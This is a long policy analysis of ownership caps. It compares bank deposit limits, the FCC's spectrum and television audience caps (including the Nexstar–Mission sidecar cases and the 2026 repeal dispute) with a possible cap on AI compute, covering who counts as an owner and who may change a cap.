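AI companies get most of their compute by ordering chips or renting capacity. A cap with the same trigger as the deposit cap would not cover either.

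In July, Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. If half of $200 billion paid for AI chips, and they cost as much per unit of computing power as H100s did in 2025 (about $31,000 each), Alphabet would gain about 3.2 million H100-equivalents in one year. Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, so its total would rise by more than 60%. Oracle, the fifth largest owner, had just over 1 million, so Google would have to buy about three companies with holdings of that size to gain as much by merger.

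The share of spending that goes to chips is a guess. Google designs its own chips, and newer chips perform more operations per dollar, so the gain could be higher. A lower share would not change the comparison much. Even if a quarter of the money went to chips, Google would add 1.6 million H100-equivalents without buying another company.

A 10% cap like the one on deposits would therefore bar the four largest owners of AI chips, all over the limit at the end of 2025, from buying any company that owned such chips. That would include a start-up with a few hundred, unless the rule had an exception like the Federal Reserve's allowance for small deals. But all four could still order as many new chips as they liked. Developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI, could lease any amount of capacity, because a lease is not an acquisition of a company.

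Such a rule might still do some good, because it would stop the largest owners from buying smaller cloud companies, which are among the few alternatives for developers who don't want to depend on those owners. It would also have to cover hardware purchases. Chips are much easier to move than depositors, so a buyer could buy a company's servers instead of the company. The bank law's phrase "substantially all" of a target's assets would not be enough, since a buyer could buy half the servers from each of several companies.

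One argument for exempting new data centres from a cap is that they add to the world's supply of compute, whereas buying another cloud company only transfers existing capacity. The argument for letting banks compete for deposits is similar. The argument for compute is weaker when chips are scarce. Google's purchases don't stop other companies from buying chips if chipmakers can expand production to meet every order. But if production is limited, each chip that goes to Google is one that a smaller company can't have, so a large order has much the same effect on rivals as a takeover.

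A cap meant to restrain the largest owners would have to apply when a company adds new chips. Regulators could require permission for each large purchase, as the FCC did for spectrum. The spectrum cap covered licences won at auction as well as those bought from a rival, so it limited both kinds of growth. For compute, sellers could check buyers against the limit, because only a few companies design and make most advanced AI chips. A company over the limit could then take delivery only of replacements for chips it retired.

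The other possibility is a limit on total holdings at all times, as in the Wells Fargo order or Brown's bill. This would be simpler to state, but if the limit is a share of the total, a company can exceed it without buying anything, because a rival has sold its chips abroad or switched off old ones. Congress dealt with a similar problem when it set the 39% limit in television. It gave owners who passed the limit by acquiring a licence two years to sell, but excused those who passed it only because the population had grown in their markets. A compute rule could likewise bar a company over the limit from adding chips but not require it to sell any.

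Under either version, companies at the limit would ask for exemptions like the one Wells Fargo received for pandemic loans. They would ask to leave out chips that served hospitals, the armed forces or university researchers, and some of these requests would be reasonable. Wells Fargo's exemption was tolerable because it covered two named government programmes whose loans were easy to identify. But the same chip can run a hospital's model in the morning and serve advertisers in the afternoon, so a regulator would have to track its use hour by hour or refuse the exemption.

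A cap on compute could do without a failing-company exception more easily than a cap on banks could. If a large owner of compute went bankrupt, its customers might lose a service they relied on, but not their savings. A court could keep the data centres running for some months and sell the chips in lots to several buyers. However, the largest owners would probably offer the highest price for all the chips together, and the bankrupt company's creditors would want to accept it.

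## Who counts as one owner

In early 2024 Mission Broadcasting held the licences for 29 American television stations. Nancie Smith owned 51% of the private company and Dennis Thatcher owned the other 49%. Nexstar ran or helped to run all 29 stations. It also guaranteed Mission's bank debt and had options to buy every station, subject to the FCC's consent. Formally, Mission was a separate owner with its own allowance under the television cap.

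Ownership caps rely on attribution rules to decide who counts as one owner. These rules list the shares, posts, loans and contracts that make one company's holdings count as another's. Under American broadcasting rules, a station normally counts as belonging to anyone with at least 5% of the votes in the company that holds its licence, and to that company's officers and directors. Banks, insurers and investment funds that stay out of management can hold just under 20% without the station counting as theirs.

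The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) explains that the broadcast ownership rules are meant to cover any interest that could give its holder significant influence over a station. A station's owner can transfer most of an owner's functions through a series of contracts without selling any shares, so voting shares are a less reliable guide to influence over a station than over an ordinary company.

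### Running a station under contract

The FCC's order concerned WADL, a small Detroit station that Mission agreed to buy for $75 million in 2023. Nexstar was already at the cap, so it could not buy WADL without getting a waiver or selling other stations. Mission's application included three draft contracts with Nexstar.

Mission could borrow some or all of the price from its banks, and Nexstar would guarantee repayment. Once Mission had the licence, Nexstar would sell all the station's advertising, set the rates, collect the money and keep 30% of it. Under a services agreement, Nexstar would also handle technical operations, keep the accounts and maintain the transmitter. Mission would pay $155,500 a month for this, and possibly a "performance bonus" that the contract did not define. Mission would keep its own senior managers and choose the programmes, though it could ask Nexstar to help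 find programmes.

Nexstar would also negotiate the fees that cable and satellite companies pay to carry WADL. NCTA, the cable trade association, expected Nexstar to add the station to its existing contracts and charge more than an independent station could.

The last contract gave Nexstar an option to buy the station later, at a price of

$$P = \max(7C - D,\; D)$$

where $C$ is the station's cash flow in the previous year and $D$ is Mission's debt, apparently including what it had borrowed for its other stations. Suppose Mission owed $300 million. The price would be $300 million unless the station's yearly cash flow exceeded about $86 million, which is more than Mission had agreed to pay for the whole station. Mission could double WADL's profits and the price would stay the same. ATVA, the cable and satellite alliance, argued that Nexstar might not need to put up any new money either, since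 it had already guaranteed the debt.

Nexstar also had an option to buy all of Mission's shares for five times Mission's yearly cash flow minus its debt, or for $100,000 if that was more.

Nexstar already included Mission's revenue and assets in its own accounts, as accounting rules require when a company controls a partner financially through contracts. It told investors that it received "substantially all" of the cash such partners had left after costs and debts. Mission argued, correctly, that accounting definitions of control don't bind the FCC. But a cap that used those definitions would have been harder to avoid, because Nexstar would have had to stop reporting Mission's revenue as its own.

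### The New York station

Most of Mission's stations made little difference to Nexstar's total under the national cap, because the cap counts each market only once and Nexstar had its own station in 25 of Mission's 26 markets. In those 25 markets, Mission mainly helped Nexstar with the separate limits on how many stations one company may own in a single market.

New York was the exception. It has about 6% of the country's television homes, and all of them would have counted toward Nexstar's reach because Mission's station there, WPIX, broadcasts on a VHF channel. The FCC put Nexstar's reach at 39.2%, which the rules allowed because population growth had raised it above the limit. With WPIX, it would have been about 45%.

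Nexstar acquired WPIX when it bought Tribune Media in 2019, then sold the station to another broadcaster, Scripps, keeping an option to buy it back. According to T Dog Media's blog post *Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting fined by FCC over New York's WPIX* (2024), Nexstar transferred the option to Mission Broadcasting, which paid Scripps $75 million, far less than a New York station normally sells for. The FCC approved that purchase in 2020.

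Mission then had Nexstar supply all of WPIX's programmes. Under FCC rules, such a contract normally counts as ownership only if the supplier has a station in the same market. That makes sense for a limit on local ownership, but for a national cap it counts the wrong contracts, because a contract extends a company's reach only in markets where it has no station already.

In March 2024 the FCC issued a notice that Nexstar had apparently taken control of WPIX without permission and broken the cap. Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture*, a law firm's summary, lists the main findings. Mission had two part-time employees at WPIX and never used its right to replace Nexstar's programmes with its own. Nexstar received all the station's revenue, and Mission would gain nothing if Nexstar exercised its option to buy the station. Nexstar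 also negotiated with cable companies on WPIX's behalf, and the FCC had not known this when it approved Mission's purchase of the station.

The FCC also reached the same result under its "equity-debt-plus" rule. A station counts as belonging to anyone who holds over 33% of the station company's total assets, in shares and loans combined, and who also supplies over 15% of the station's programming or has another station in the same market. Under FCC policy, a guarantee backed by collateral counts as a loan up to the collateral's value, so Nexstar's support for Mission's debt brought Nexstar within the rule.

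The proposed penalties came to $1,837,185. Nexstar's share was two thirds, about as much as its revenue in two hours. The order to give up the station mattered more. Mission had to sell WPIX to an outsider within 12 months, or sell it to Nexstar, which would then have to sell enough other stations to comply with the cap.

Nexstar's chairman, Perry Sook, answered in a company statement that the FCC had approved the programming contract in 2020. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now the FCC's chairman, accepted that Nexstar might have too much control over WPIX. But he worried, The Desk reported, that the agency could undermine companies' "reasonable reliance" on its earlier decisions. The objection has some force, since companies can't plan if a regulator approves their contracts and later cites them as evidence of a breach. However, the FCC also relied on the companies' behavior since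 2020 and on an arrangement they had not disclosed to it.

The notice was a preliminary finding that the FCC limited to the facts of this case (Communications Daily, *Nexstar, Mission $1.8 Million NAL Creates Uncertainty for Other Broadcasters*, 2024). Other groups with sidecars, the industry's term for partners like Mission, still had to guess which combination of contracts would break the FCC's rules.

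A month later, FCC staff approved the purchase of WADL, but only on conditions meant to keep Mission independent. The staff accepted that no single contract broke a rule, but objected to the contracts in combination. Carr complained in a published statement that the staff were either prejudging the WPIX case or making new policy without authority. Mission later dropped the purchase.

A sidecar can also hold a station until the rules change. Sinclair, another large group, agreed in 2013 to buy nine stations, resold some to comply with local ownership limits, and kept managing those. In 2026 it asked to buy one of them, WSWB in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and the FCC granted a waiver. Sinclair had argued that an outsider was unlikely to buy the station and run it alone because it needed too much investment, according to TV Technology's *FCC Grants WSWB TV License Transfer to Sinclair*. That was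 probably true by then, but 13 years under another company's management may have been part of the reason.

### Sinclair's buyers

In May 2017, about a year and a half before Nexstar agreed to buy Tribune Media, Sinclair agreed to buy it for $3.9 billion. To stay under the national cap, Sinclair proposed to sell Tribune's Chicago station, WGN, to a company owned by Steven Fader for $60 million. Fader had no broadcasting experience and ran a group of car dealerships in which Sinclair's chairman, David Smith, had a controlling interest. Sinclair would have sold WGN's advertising, provided other services and held an option to buy the station. It also planned to sell stations in Dallas and Houston to Cunningham Broadcasting, which had long-standing ties to the Smith family.

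In July 2018 the FCC voted unanimously to send the merger to an administrative judge for a hearing on whether Sinclair was the real buyer of WGN and whether it had been candid about the sales. Hearings are slow, and Tribune abandoned the merger in August, before the judge had ruled. In 2020 Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million to settle several FCC investigations, including one into what it had disclosed about these sales.

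The FCC could stop Sinclair's merger by raising a question, because the merger could not close without its approval. The FCC acted on WPIX more than three years after the purchase, and had to make a case against two companies that were already running the station.

### Percentages, and control without them

The 1994 spectrum cap identified owners mainly by the percentage they held. A stake of 20% in a licensee generally counted, although small businesses and rural telephone companies could hold up to 40% before their stake counted. In 1999 the FCC gave passive institutional investors the same 40% allowance. Anyone whose stake counted was charged with all of the licensee's spectrum. If five companies each owned a fifth of a licensee with 30 MHz, each would have been charged with the full 30 MHz, for a total of 150 MHz.

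For stakes held through other companies, the FCC multiplied the percentages but treated any stake above 50% as 100%. If company A owned 45% of company B, and B owned 40% of a licensee, A's stake in the licensee was 18% and the licence did not count as A's. If A owned 51% of B, its stake in the licensee was 40% and the licence did count. A company could work out in advance how much of B it could buy before the licence counted.

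The FCC looked beyond shareholdings in a dispute over Dish, the satellite television company. In a spectrum auction that ended in January 2015, two small companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won licences for $13.3 billion. They claimed $3.3 billion in bidding credits, a discount for very small businesses. Dish owned 85% of each and had lent them most of the money. That August, the FCC found that Dish controlled both companies in fact, regardless of who formally managed them. It therefore added Dish's revenue to theirs, which made them far too large for the discount.

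That case did not involve a cap, but it raised the same question the FCC later faced at WPIX. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's reasoning but told it to give the bidders a chance to change their contracts. The FCC found the changes inadequate, and the court upheld that decision in 2022, seven years after the auction. It is harder to structure a deal to avoid a test of control in fact than to stay under a percentage limit, but the test can take years to apply.

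### One cluster, several owners

Different firms already own, operate and use the same AI data centre. The buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, belong to a joint venture between the builder Crusoe and investment firms including Blue Owl. JPMorgan lent money to build them. Oracle leases the buildings and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle.

Sometimes a separate financing company owns the chips. In January 2026 Apollo, an investment firm, announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, which was buying Nvidia chips to lease to xAI, now SpaceXAI. Nvidia was also an investor in Valor Compute Infrastructure, so it owned part of the company that bought its chips.

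Meta split the ownership of its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana in 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of the venture that owns the site, while Meta kept 20% and leases the buildings. Meta does not include the venture in its consolidated accounts. A cap on data-centre capacity based on those accounts would therefore leave Hyperion out of Meta's total, although the same test would have covered Mission Broadcasting.

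Investors in AI developers are often their suppliers too. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google, which supplies chips to Anthropic, held about 14% of that company in early 2025, without voting rights. A compute cap that used the 20% threshold from the spectrum rules would have counted OpenAI's compute toward Microsoft's total, but not Anthropic's toward Google's.

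The equity-debt-plus rule would suit these relationships better because it tests money and supply together. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and its main cloud supplier owns $27 billion of its shares. That is 27% of the developer's assets, which is below the 33% threshold. If the supplier also guarantees $10 billion of the developer's loans and backs the guarantee fully with collateral, its total rises to 37%, and the developer's compute counts as the supplier's. Large technology companies give guarantees in this industry. In 2025 Google agreed to back $3.2 billion of a small cloud company's lease obligations at data centres owned by TeraWulf, and received rights to about 14% of TeraWulf's shares.

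To see how much depends on the choice of owner, take a country with 10 million H100-equivalents and a 10% cap, which allows each company 1 million. A financing company owns a cluster of 500,000. A cloud company operates it, an AI developer rents all of it, and a bank has lent most of the purchase price. The other holdings below are what each company would already have under the same rule:

| Company | Role in the cluster | Other holdings | Total if the cluster counts | Share |
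|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financing company** | Owner | 0 | 500,000 | 5% |
| **Cloud company** | Operator | 700,000 | 1,200,000 | 12% |
| **Developer** | Tenant | 600,000 | 1,100,000 | 11% |
| **Bank** | Lender | 800,000 | 1,300,000 | 13% |

If only the legal owner counts, all four companies comply. The cloud company could keep growing by having a new financing company buy each cluster, much as Nexstar could add New York through Mission. If the regulator instead attributes the cluster to any of the other three companies, that company is over the limit.

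Counting it toward the holdings of all four would turn 5% of the country's compute into 20 percentage points of holdings. The cap would still have some use. If each chip counted for both its owner and its user, a 10% limit would still require at least ten owners and at least ten users, because no company could pass 10% in either role. But the shares could total 200% and, like television reach, would not measure concentration.

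A more serious mistake would be to calculate the national total by adding up companies' reports. If each chip appeared in two reports, the total would be 20 million instead of 10 million. The cloud company's 1.2 million chips would look like 6% of the total instead of 12%, and a 10% cap would allow it 2 million, a fifth of the real supply. The regulator can count a chip toward several companies' holdings, but it has to count that chip only once in the national total.

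Which company should count as the cluster's owner depends on the purpose of the cap. If the concern is who can train the most powerful models, it makes sense to count the developer. If the concern is that a few cloud companies could cut off their customers, the operator matters more. A bank usually has no say over how a borrower uses its chips, so there is little reason to count the bank unless the borrower defaults or the loan contract gives the bank a say.

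### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the companies that develop it. Its sample statute covers any "individual or entity" that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to reduce safety risks and do not propose a limit on compute, but their reasons for regulating companies are relevant to deciding who such a limit should apply to.

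They argue that a threshold on the computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Regulators would also have to decide which computation counts as training. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

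Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some risks come from the company as a whole. A spy could steal an important algorithm, or two models that are safe alone could be dangerous together. They compare AI developers to banks, where one failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

A compute cap that counted capacity against the developer using it would be simple to apply to Abilene. The capacity OpenAI uses there would count toward OpenAI's limit, whoever owns the buildings or the chips. But the cap would ignore Oracle's power as a supplier, and a cloud company could own half the country's chips if it rented them to enough developers.

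Defenders of training thresholds have a different objection, which is that a spending threshold could miss a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is the best available first filter, partly because a developer can estimate it before a model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models may still need some rules of their own and see the high threshold as an advantage because it spares small companies.

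A rule about entities also needs an attribution rule to determine when related companies count as one. Under the sample wording, two sister companies that each spent $600 million could fall outside the statute unless it combined their spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention regulating closely related groups of companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI combines the two kinds of threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with over $10^{26}$ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

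The California law defines affiliates by common control, which would cover an ordinary subsidiary. But regulators would argue again about what control means over a partner like Mission, which has its own shareholders and service contracts.

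## Who has the power to change a cap

By March 2026 the head of the FCC's Media Bureau, a staff division, had waived the television cap so that Nexstar could buy Tegna. The waiver let Nexstar grow past the cap without a partner like Mission. In August the commissioners voted to repeal the cap for every owner. Opponents say both decisions were unlawful, because Congress set the limit at 39% in 2004 and only Congress can change it.

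The 10% deposit cap is in a statute, so changing it takes another act of Congress. The FCC wrote the spectrum cap itself and could end it with a vote. States may alter the 30% limit on deposits within their borders. The television cap is harder to classify because it is an FCC rule, but Congress chose the number.

### From three stations to twelve

The Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, set no limit on how many stations one company could own. The FCC adopted the three-station limit in 1941 under its general power to make rules in the public interest, and used the same power to raise it to five and then seven.

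Storer Broadcasting, which already had five television stations and wanted another in Miami, challenged the limits in court. It argued that the FCC had to hear each application on its merits and could not refuse one because of a numerical cap. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC, noting that an applicant over the limit could still ask for a waiver.

In 1984 the FCC raised the limit to twelve stations and set it to expire after six years. It had concluded that immediate repeal would not harm competition or the range of viewpoints, and kept a temporary limit only to prevent a sudden reshuffling of the industry. Gomez recounts that Congress used a spending act to block the phase-out and make the FCC reconsider. In 1985 the FCC dropped the expiry date and added the 25% audience limit. In the July 2026 draft of its repeal order, the FCC attributes these changes to its own caution.

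Congress has intervened in most of the later changes too:

| Year | Limit | Who chose it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1941–1954** | 3 stations, then 5, then 7 | FCC | Storer sued and lost |
| **1984** | 12 stations, expiring after six years | FCC | Congress blocked the expiry |
| **1985** | 12 stations and 25% of households | FCC, after Congress told it to reconsider | Congress replaced both limits in 1996 |
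| **1996** | 35% | Congress | The networks sued, and a court told the FCC to justify the limit or change it |
| **2003** | 45% | FCC | A court suspended it, and Congress then replaced it |
| **2004** | 39% | Congress | Station owners pressed the FCC to repeal it |
| **2026** | None, from January 2027 | FCC | Unions, nonprofit groups and the cable industry sued |

### Fox Television v. FCC

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" by raising the audience limit to 35% and removing the limit on the number of stations. The House of Representatives had considered an audience limit of 50%, until Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on its telecommunications subcommittee, won an amendment to make it 35%. Section 202(h) of the act also required the FCC to review all its ownership rules every two years and to repeal or change any that no longer served the public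 interest.

The FCC finished its first review in 2000 and kept the 35% limit because it wanted to see how the industry responded to the recent increase. Fox and other network owners sued. In *Fox Television Stations v. FCC* (2002), the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not shown how the cap helped localism, competition or the diversity of viewpoints. The agency also hadn't explained why it no longer believed its 1984 conclusion that it could safely repeal the limit. The judges left the cap in force but told the FCC to reconsider it.

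The FCC had argued that it should respect the 35% cap Congress had just chosen. The court answered that 35% was "only the starting point" for the reviews Congress had ordered. When the FCC asked for a rehearing and repeated the argument, the judges replied that Congress could have protected the cap by putting it "in the statute itself".

The two-year review made the cap fragile because the FCC had to justify it with new evidence each time, and the networks could end it by winning a single challenge.

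In June 2003 the FCC voted three to two to raise the limit to 45%, to let the networks buy more stations so that they could compete with cable and satellite television. It kept a cap to protect affiliates, the separate companies that own most of the stations carrying a network's programmes. The FCC thought affiliates could bargain for programmes suited to their communities only if the networks did not own too many stations themselves. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended the new rules in September, before they took effect. In January 2004 Congress set the limit at 39%, and the court then dropped that part of the case as moot.

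### Section 629

The 39% figure is in section 629 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2004, a long spending law. The section made four changes to the 1996 act:

- It replaced "35 percent" with "39 percent" in the instruction to the FCC to modify its rules.
- It required the FCC to review its ownership rules every four years instead of every two, and excluded "any rules relating to" the 39% limit from that review.
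- It gave an owner that passes 39% by acquiring a licence two years to comply.
- It barred forbearance for owners above 39%. Forbearance is the FCC's power to stop enforcing parts of communications law that it considers unnecessary.

Section 629 says neither that the FCC may later change the figure nor that it may not.

### Two readings of the same act

In its July draft, the FCC argues that it kept the power to change the cap:

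1. The cap began as an FCC rule. An agency that may make a rule may generally change or repeal it.
2. Congress told the FCC to modify that rule in 1996 and 2004. It did not enact a ban of its own on large owners.
3. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit read this instruction as setting only a starting point.
4. Congress used the same words in 2004. Courts presume that Congress knows how they have interpreted a phrase when it uses the phrase again. Members had also introduced bills to write a fixed 35% cap into the Communications Act, and Congress did not pass them.
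5. The FCC may therefore change the figure again, or repeal the cap, if the public interest requires it.

Gomez reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. Congress acted in 2004 because the FCC had raised the cap and Congress wanted it lower.
2. The D.C. Circuit called 35% a starting point because the law at that time required the FCC to keep reviewing it. Congress then took the 39% limit out of the review, so the reason for that ruling no longer applies.
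3. An agency needs forbearance only to set aside a statute, since it can change its own rules. By barring forbearance, Congress showed that it regarded the cap as part of the statute and did not want the FCC to weaken it.
4. The two-year deadline refers to "the 39 percent national audience reach limitation", a specific number. It does not refer to whatever limit the FCC's rules contain.
5. The figure is therefore fixed until Congress changes it, and the FCC may neither repeal the cap nor waive it.

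Both sides can use the exclusion from periodic review to support their position. The FCC says the exclusion ended its duty to review the cap but not its power to do so. Without the exclusion, the agency would have had to review the cap in 2006, only two years after Congress set it. The FCC also argues that Congress would have had no reason to exempt the cap from a review of FCC rules if the cap were not an FCC rule. The Third Circuit seemed to allow for this view in 2004, when it said the FCC could still consider the UHF discount outside the periodic review.

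But under the FCC's reading of the 2004 act, Congress reversed an increase it disliked and yet left the agency free to try again, which would be odd. The FCC replies that it would have had to take public comments and show that another change served the public interest, and that over twenty years have passed in any case. Those requirements would only have delayed a new increase.

The two sides also quote the rehearing decision differently. The FCC says the court explained how Congress could have taken away the agency's power to alter the cap. Gomez quotes more of the court's sentence, which is about how Congress could have insulated the cap "from review under § 202(h)". Congress did so in 2004, though by a different method from the one the court had suggested. The sentence therefore supports the FCC's position less than the draft implies, and it does not settle whether the agency can change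 the cap outside that review.

The forbearance argument is the weakest part of Gomez's case. The FCC's forbearance power covers telecommunications companies, such as telephone carriers, and the agency has said that it does not extend to broadcasters. Congress may therefore have barred the FCC from using a power it never had. If so, the bar is better evidence of what members of Congress believed than of what they enacted.

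Her argument about the deadline is stronger. If the FCC repeals its rule, a federal statute will still give owners two years to comply with a limit that no longer exists. The FCC regards the clause as a grace period for the rule in force at the time, and says the reference to 39% only describes that rule. That is possible, but Congress could easily have written "the limit in the Commission's rules" instead of 39%.

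People who took part in the 2004 negotiations mostly support Gomez. She quotes DeLay, who wrote in August 2026 that the cap is "a statute, not a suggestion". Michael O'Rielly, who took part in the talks and later became a Republican FCC commissioner, has also said the agency can't change it. The FCC acknowledges that some members of Congress said similar things at the time, but replies that courts apply the words Congress passed. In *Fox*, the D.C. Circuit gave little weight to a statement that 35% should settle the matter "for many years to come".

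The FCC also relies on the consistency of its position. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, but they may give weight to a reading that an agency adopted early and has kept. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, cites "an unbroken line of FCC Chairs" who believed that the agency could change the cap. He includes President Biden's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, because she voted for the 2016 decision, which claimed this power and used it to tighten the cap. However, Rosenworcel dissented from a 2017 proposal to reconsider the cap, when the FCC was preparing to loosen it, and the July draft notes that the dissenters denied that the FCC had the power.

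The wording of section 629 gives the FCC a slightly better case, because Congress had already shown that it could explicitly bar the agency from weakening a rule. In 2000 Congress told the FCC to change its low-power FM radio rules to protect existing stations from interference, and said the FCC "may not" eliminate or reduce those protections unless a later act expressly allowed it. In 2004 the FCC recommended removing one of the protections after a study found little risk of interference, but it had to wait until Congress passed a new law at the end of 2010. A similar ban in section 629 would have ruled out the 2026 repeal. The history of the 2004 act favours Gomez, though, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

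### The waiver for Nexstar

Whether the FCC could waive the cap depends on the same dispute. An agency may usually waive its own rule for good cause, as the Supreme Court assumed in the Storer case, but it can't waive a statute unless Congress has authorized it to.

The Media Bureau treated the cap as a rule. On 19 March 2026 it approved Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, which would give the company a reach of 54.5% even with the UHF discount. The Bureau gave much the same reasons as the FCC later gave for repealing the cap. In the approval order, the FCC also used a measure by which Nexstar looks far smaller, pointing out that the company would own 259 stations after selling six, less than 15% of the country's 1,777 full-power stations.

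In return, Nexstar promised to produce more local news in the markets it was entering and to let cable and satellite companies extend their existing contracts at current rates for a limited time. The bureau also waived a separate rule so that Nexstar could own more than two stations in each of 21 local markets, as the FCC (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in May.

Opponents had trouble challenging the decision because staff had made it. Under federal law, they generally have to ask the commissioners to review a staff decision before they can appeal to a court, and the commissioners can delay that review. The opponents applied for review the day after the approval. They then asked the D.C. Circuit to make the full commission act, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Coalition Urges D.C. Circuit to Halt FCC Approval*. On 9 July the court refused to suspend the approval in *Broadband Communications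 Association of Pennsylvania, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), without settling whether the waiver was lawful.

A federal court in Sacramento, California, did keep the companies apart after a group of states and the satellite company DirecTV sued. Chief Judge Troy Nunley first issued a temporary order to stop Nexstar from absorbing Tegna. On 17 April he replaced it with a preliminary injunction that requires Nexstar to keep Tegna separate during the lawsuit, as described in Radio & Television Business Report's *With California Move, D.C. Appeals Court Nixes Nexstar/TEGNA Stay*. He found that the states and DirecTV were likely to prove that the merger violates antitrust law.

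Nexstar had already completed the purchase, and the companies told the court they could not undo some steps they had taken. The judge later clarified that Nexstar's executives could not sit on Tegna's board. He also reprimanded the companies for not disclosing that three Nexstar officials had joined it, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*.

In July Nexstar asked the Ninth Circuit to narrow the nationwide injunction (Patton 2026, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*). Three judges held a hearing on 17 November (Jacobson 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). They asked how Nexstar could keep Tegna's stations in 31 markets independent while merging with the rest of Tegna (Clough 2026, *9th Circ. Probes Nexstar Plan To Carve Out Tegna Stations*). They had apparently not ruled by the start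 of December.

The FCC could waive its own ownership limit, but it could not waive the antitrust laws, which states and private companies can enforce without its consent. As a result, Nexstar owns Tegna but cannot yet run it.

### The repeal and the lawsuits

On 6 August Carr and Olivia Trusty voted to repeal the cap, and Gomez voted against. The FCC (2026) described the decision as its first change to the rule in over twenty years. In the July draft, it had cited the Nexstar deal, which had received a waiver that opponents considered unlawful, as a reason to act. It argued that repealing the cap would be more efficient than keeping it and granting waivers.

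On 2 October, the day after the FCC released the text of its decision, ten state and regional cable associations asked the agency to suspend it. In the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026), they argue that the repeal violates the 2004 act and is arbitrary. Broadcasters urged the FCC to refuse, according to Law360's *Delay In 39% Audience Cap Lift Not Needed, Broadcasters Say*. The cable companies also have a financial interest, because they expect larger owners to charge them more for stations.

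By late November the dispute had reached both the Ninth and D.C. Circuits. The coalition of unions and nonprofit groups has asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal before it takes effect in January. It argues that mergers would cause "irreparable harm" before the judges could decide the case (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Nexstar's difficulty separating from Tegna gives that argument some support. The request was still pending at the start of December.

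Federal law normally sends competing challenges to one agency decision to a single court. The choice of court could matter because the D.C. Circuit has to follow *Fox*, its own precedent, but the Ninth Circuit does not. Even the D.C. Circuit would have to decide what section 629 changed, because Congress passed it two years after *Fox*.

If the FCC wins, owners will be free of the cap, but by the agency's own reasoning, a later majority could set a new one at 39%, or at 20%, without asking Congress. If Gomez is right, the FCC can't lower the cap either. The 2016 decision to abolish the UHF discount would then also be in doubt, because it tightened the cap.

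### States and their deposit caps

The 30% limit on deposits within a state applies unless the state changes or drops it. A state may do either, provided that it does not discriminate against banks from other states. The four states with no limit at the end of 2005 had therefore chosen to drop it.

If a state drops its limit, the national one still applies. A bank with 8% of US deposits could make a purchase that gave it half the deposits in a state without a limit, as long as its national share stayed at or below 10% and the deal passed antitrust review. Missouri's 13% limit would prohibit the same purchase there.

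This arrangement suits a country where people disagree about large banks. North Dakota could protect its small banks without forcing Michigan to do the same. The arrangement also limits the damage from a bad decision, because a state that drops its cap mostly affects its own depositors.

State caps on compute would work less well than state caps on bank deposits. People usually keep their money at a bank with a branch near them, but they can use an AI model that runs in another state without noticing. If one state capped the number of chips a company could install there, the company could build its next data centre across the border and serve the same customers. The first state would lose the investment and tax revenue without limiting the company's total compute. Other states would then have a reason to set no cap, so as to attract data centres.

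### A compute cap by statute

If Congress set a compute cap by statute, companies that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade both houses and normally the president. The same requirement has helped keep the deposit cap at 10% for 32 years.

Section 629 shows that the wording matters. A statute that told an agency to "modify its rules" to include a 25% cap would invite the same lawsuit. A safer statute would forbid buying or installing chips above the limit and bar the agency from raising, waiving or repealing it. It would also have to say who may change how the agency counts compute, since an agency that can't change the limit could still loosen it by counting only part of some chips' compute.

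Permanence can be a drawback for a resource that grows as fast as compute. A quantity cap would soon become too tight, and Congress might be too divided to raise it. Congress could use a share cap instead, or let the agency adjust a quantity cap within a range.

No Congress can prevent a later one from changing the law. Congress has intervened on television ownership three times, and twice, in 1984 and 2004, it did so through a spending law that members were under pressure to pass. A company near a compute cap could ask its allies in Congress to add a clause to the next spending bill that changes the cap.

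### A compute cap by agency rule

An agency could write a cap more quickly than Congress and revise it as chips improved, but it would first need the legal power to do so. The FCC could limit station ownership because Congress had put it in charge of broadcast licences in 1934. No American agency has comparable authority over who may own AI chips inside the country.

Courts would probably require an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it capped AI compute. The "major questions" doctrine requires such permission for decisions of great economic and political importance. Some opponents of repealing the television cap cited this doctrine, and the FCC answered that it has regulated broadcast ownership since Congress passed the Communications Act. An agency that capped compute under an old statute written for another purpose could not make that argument.

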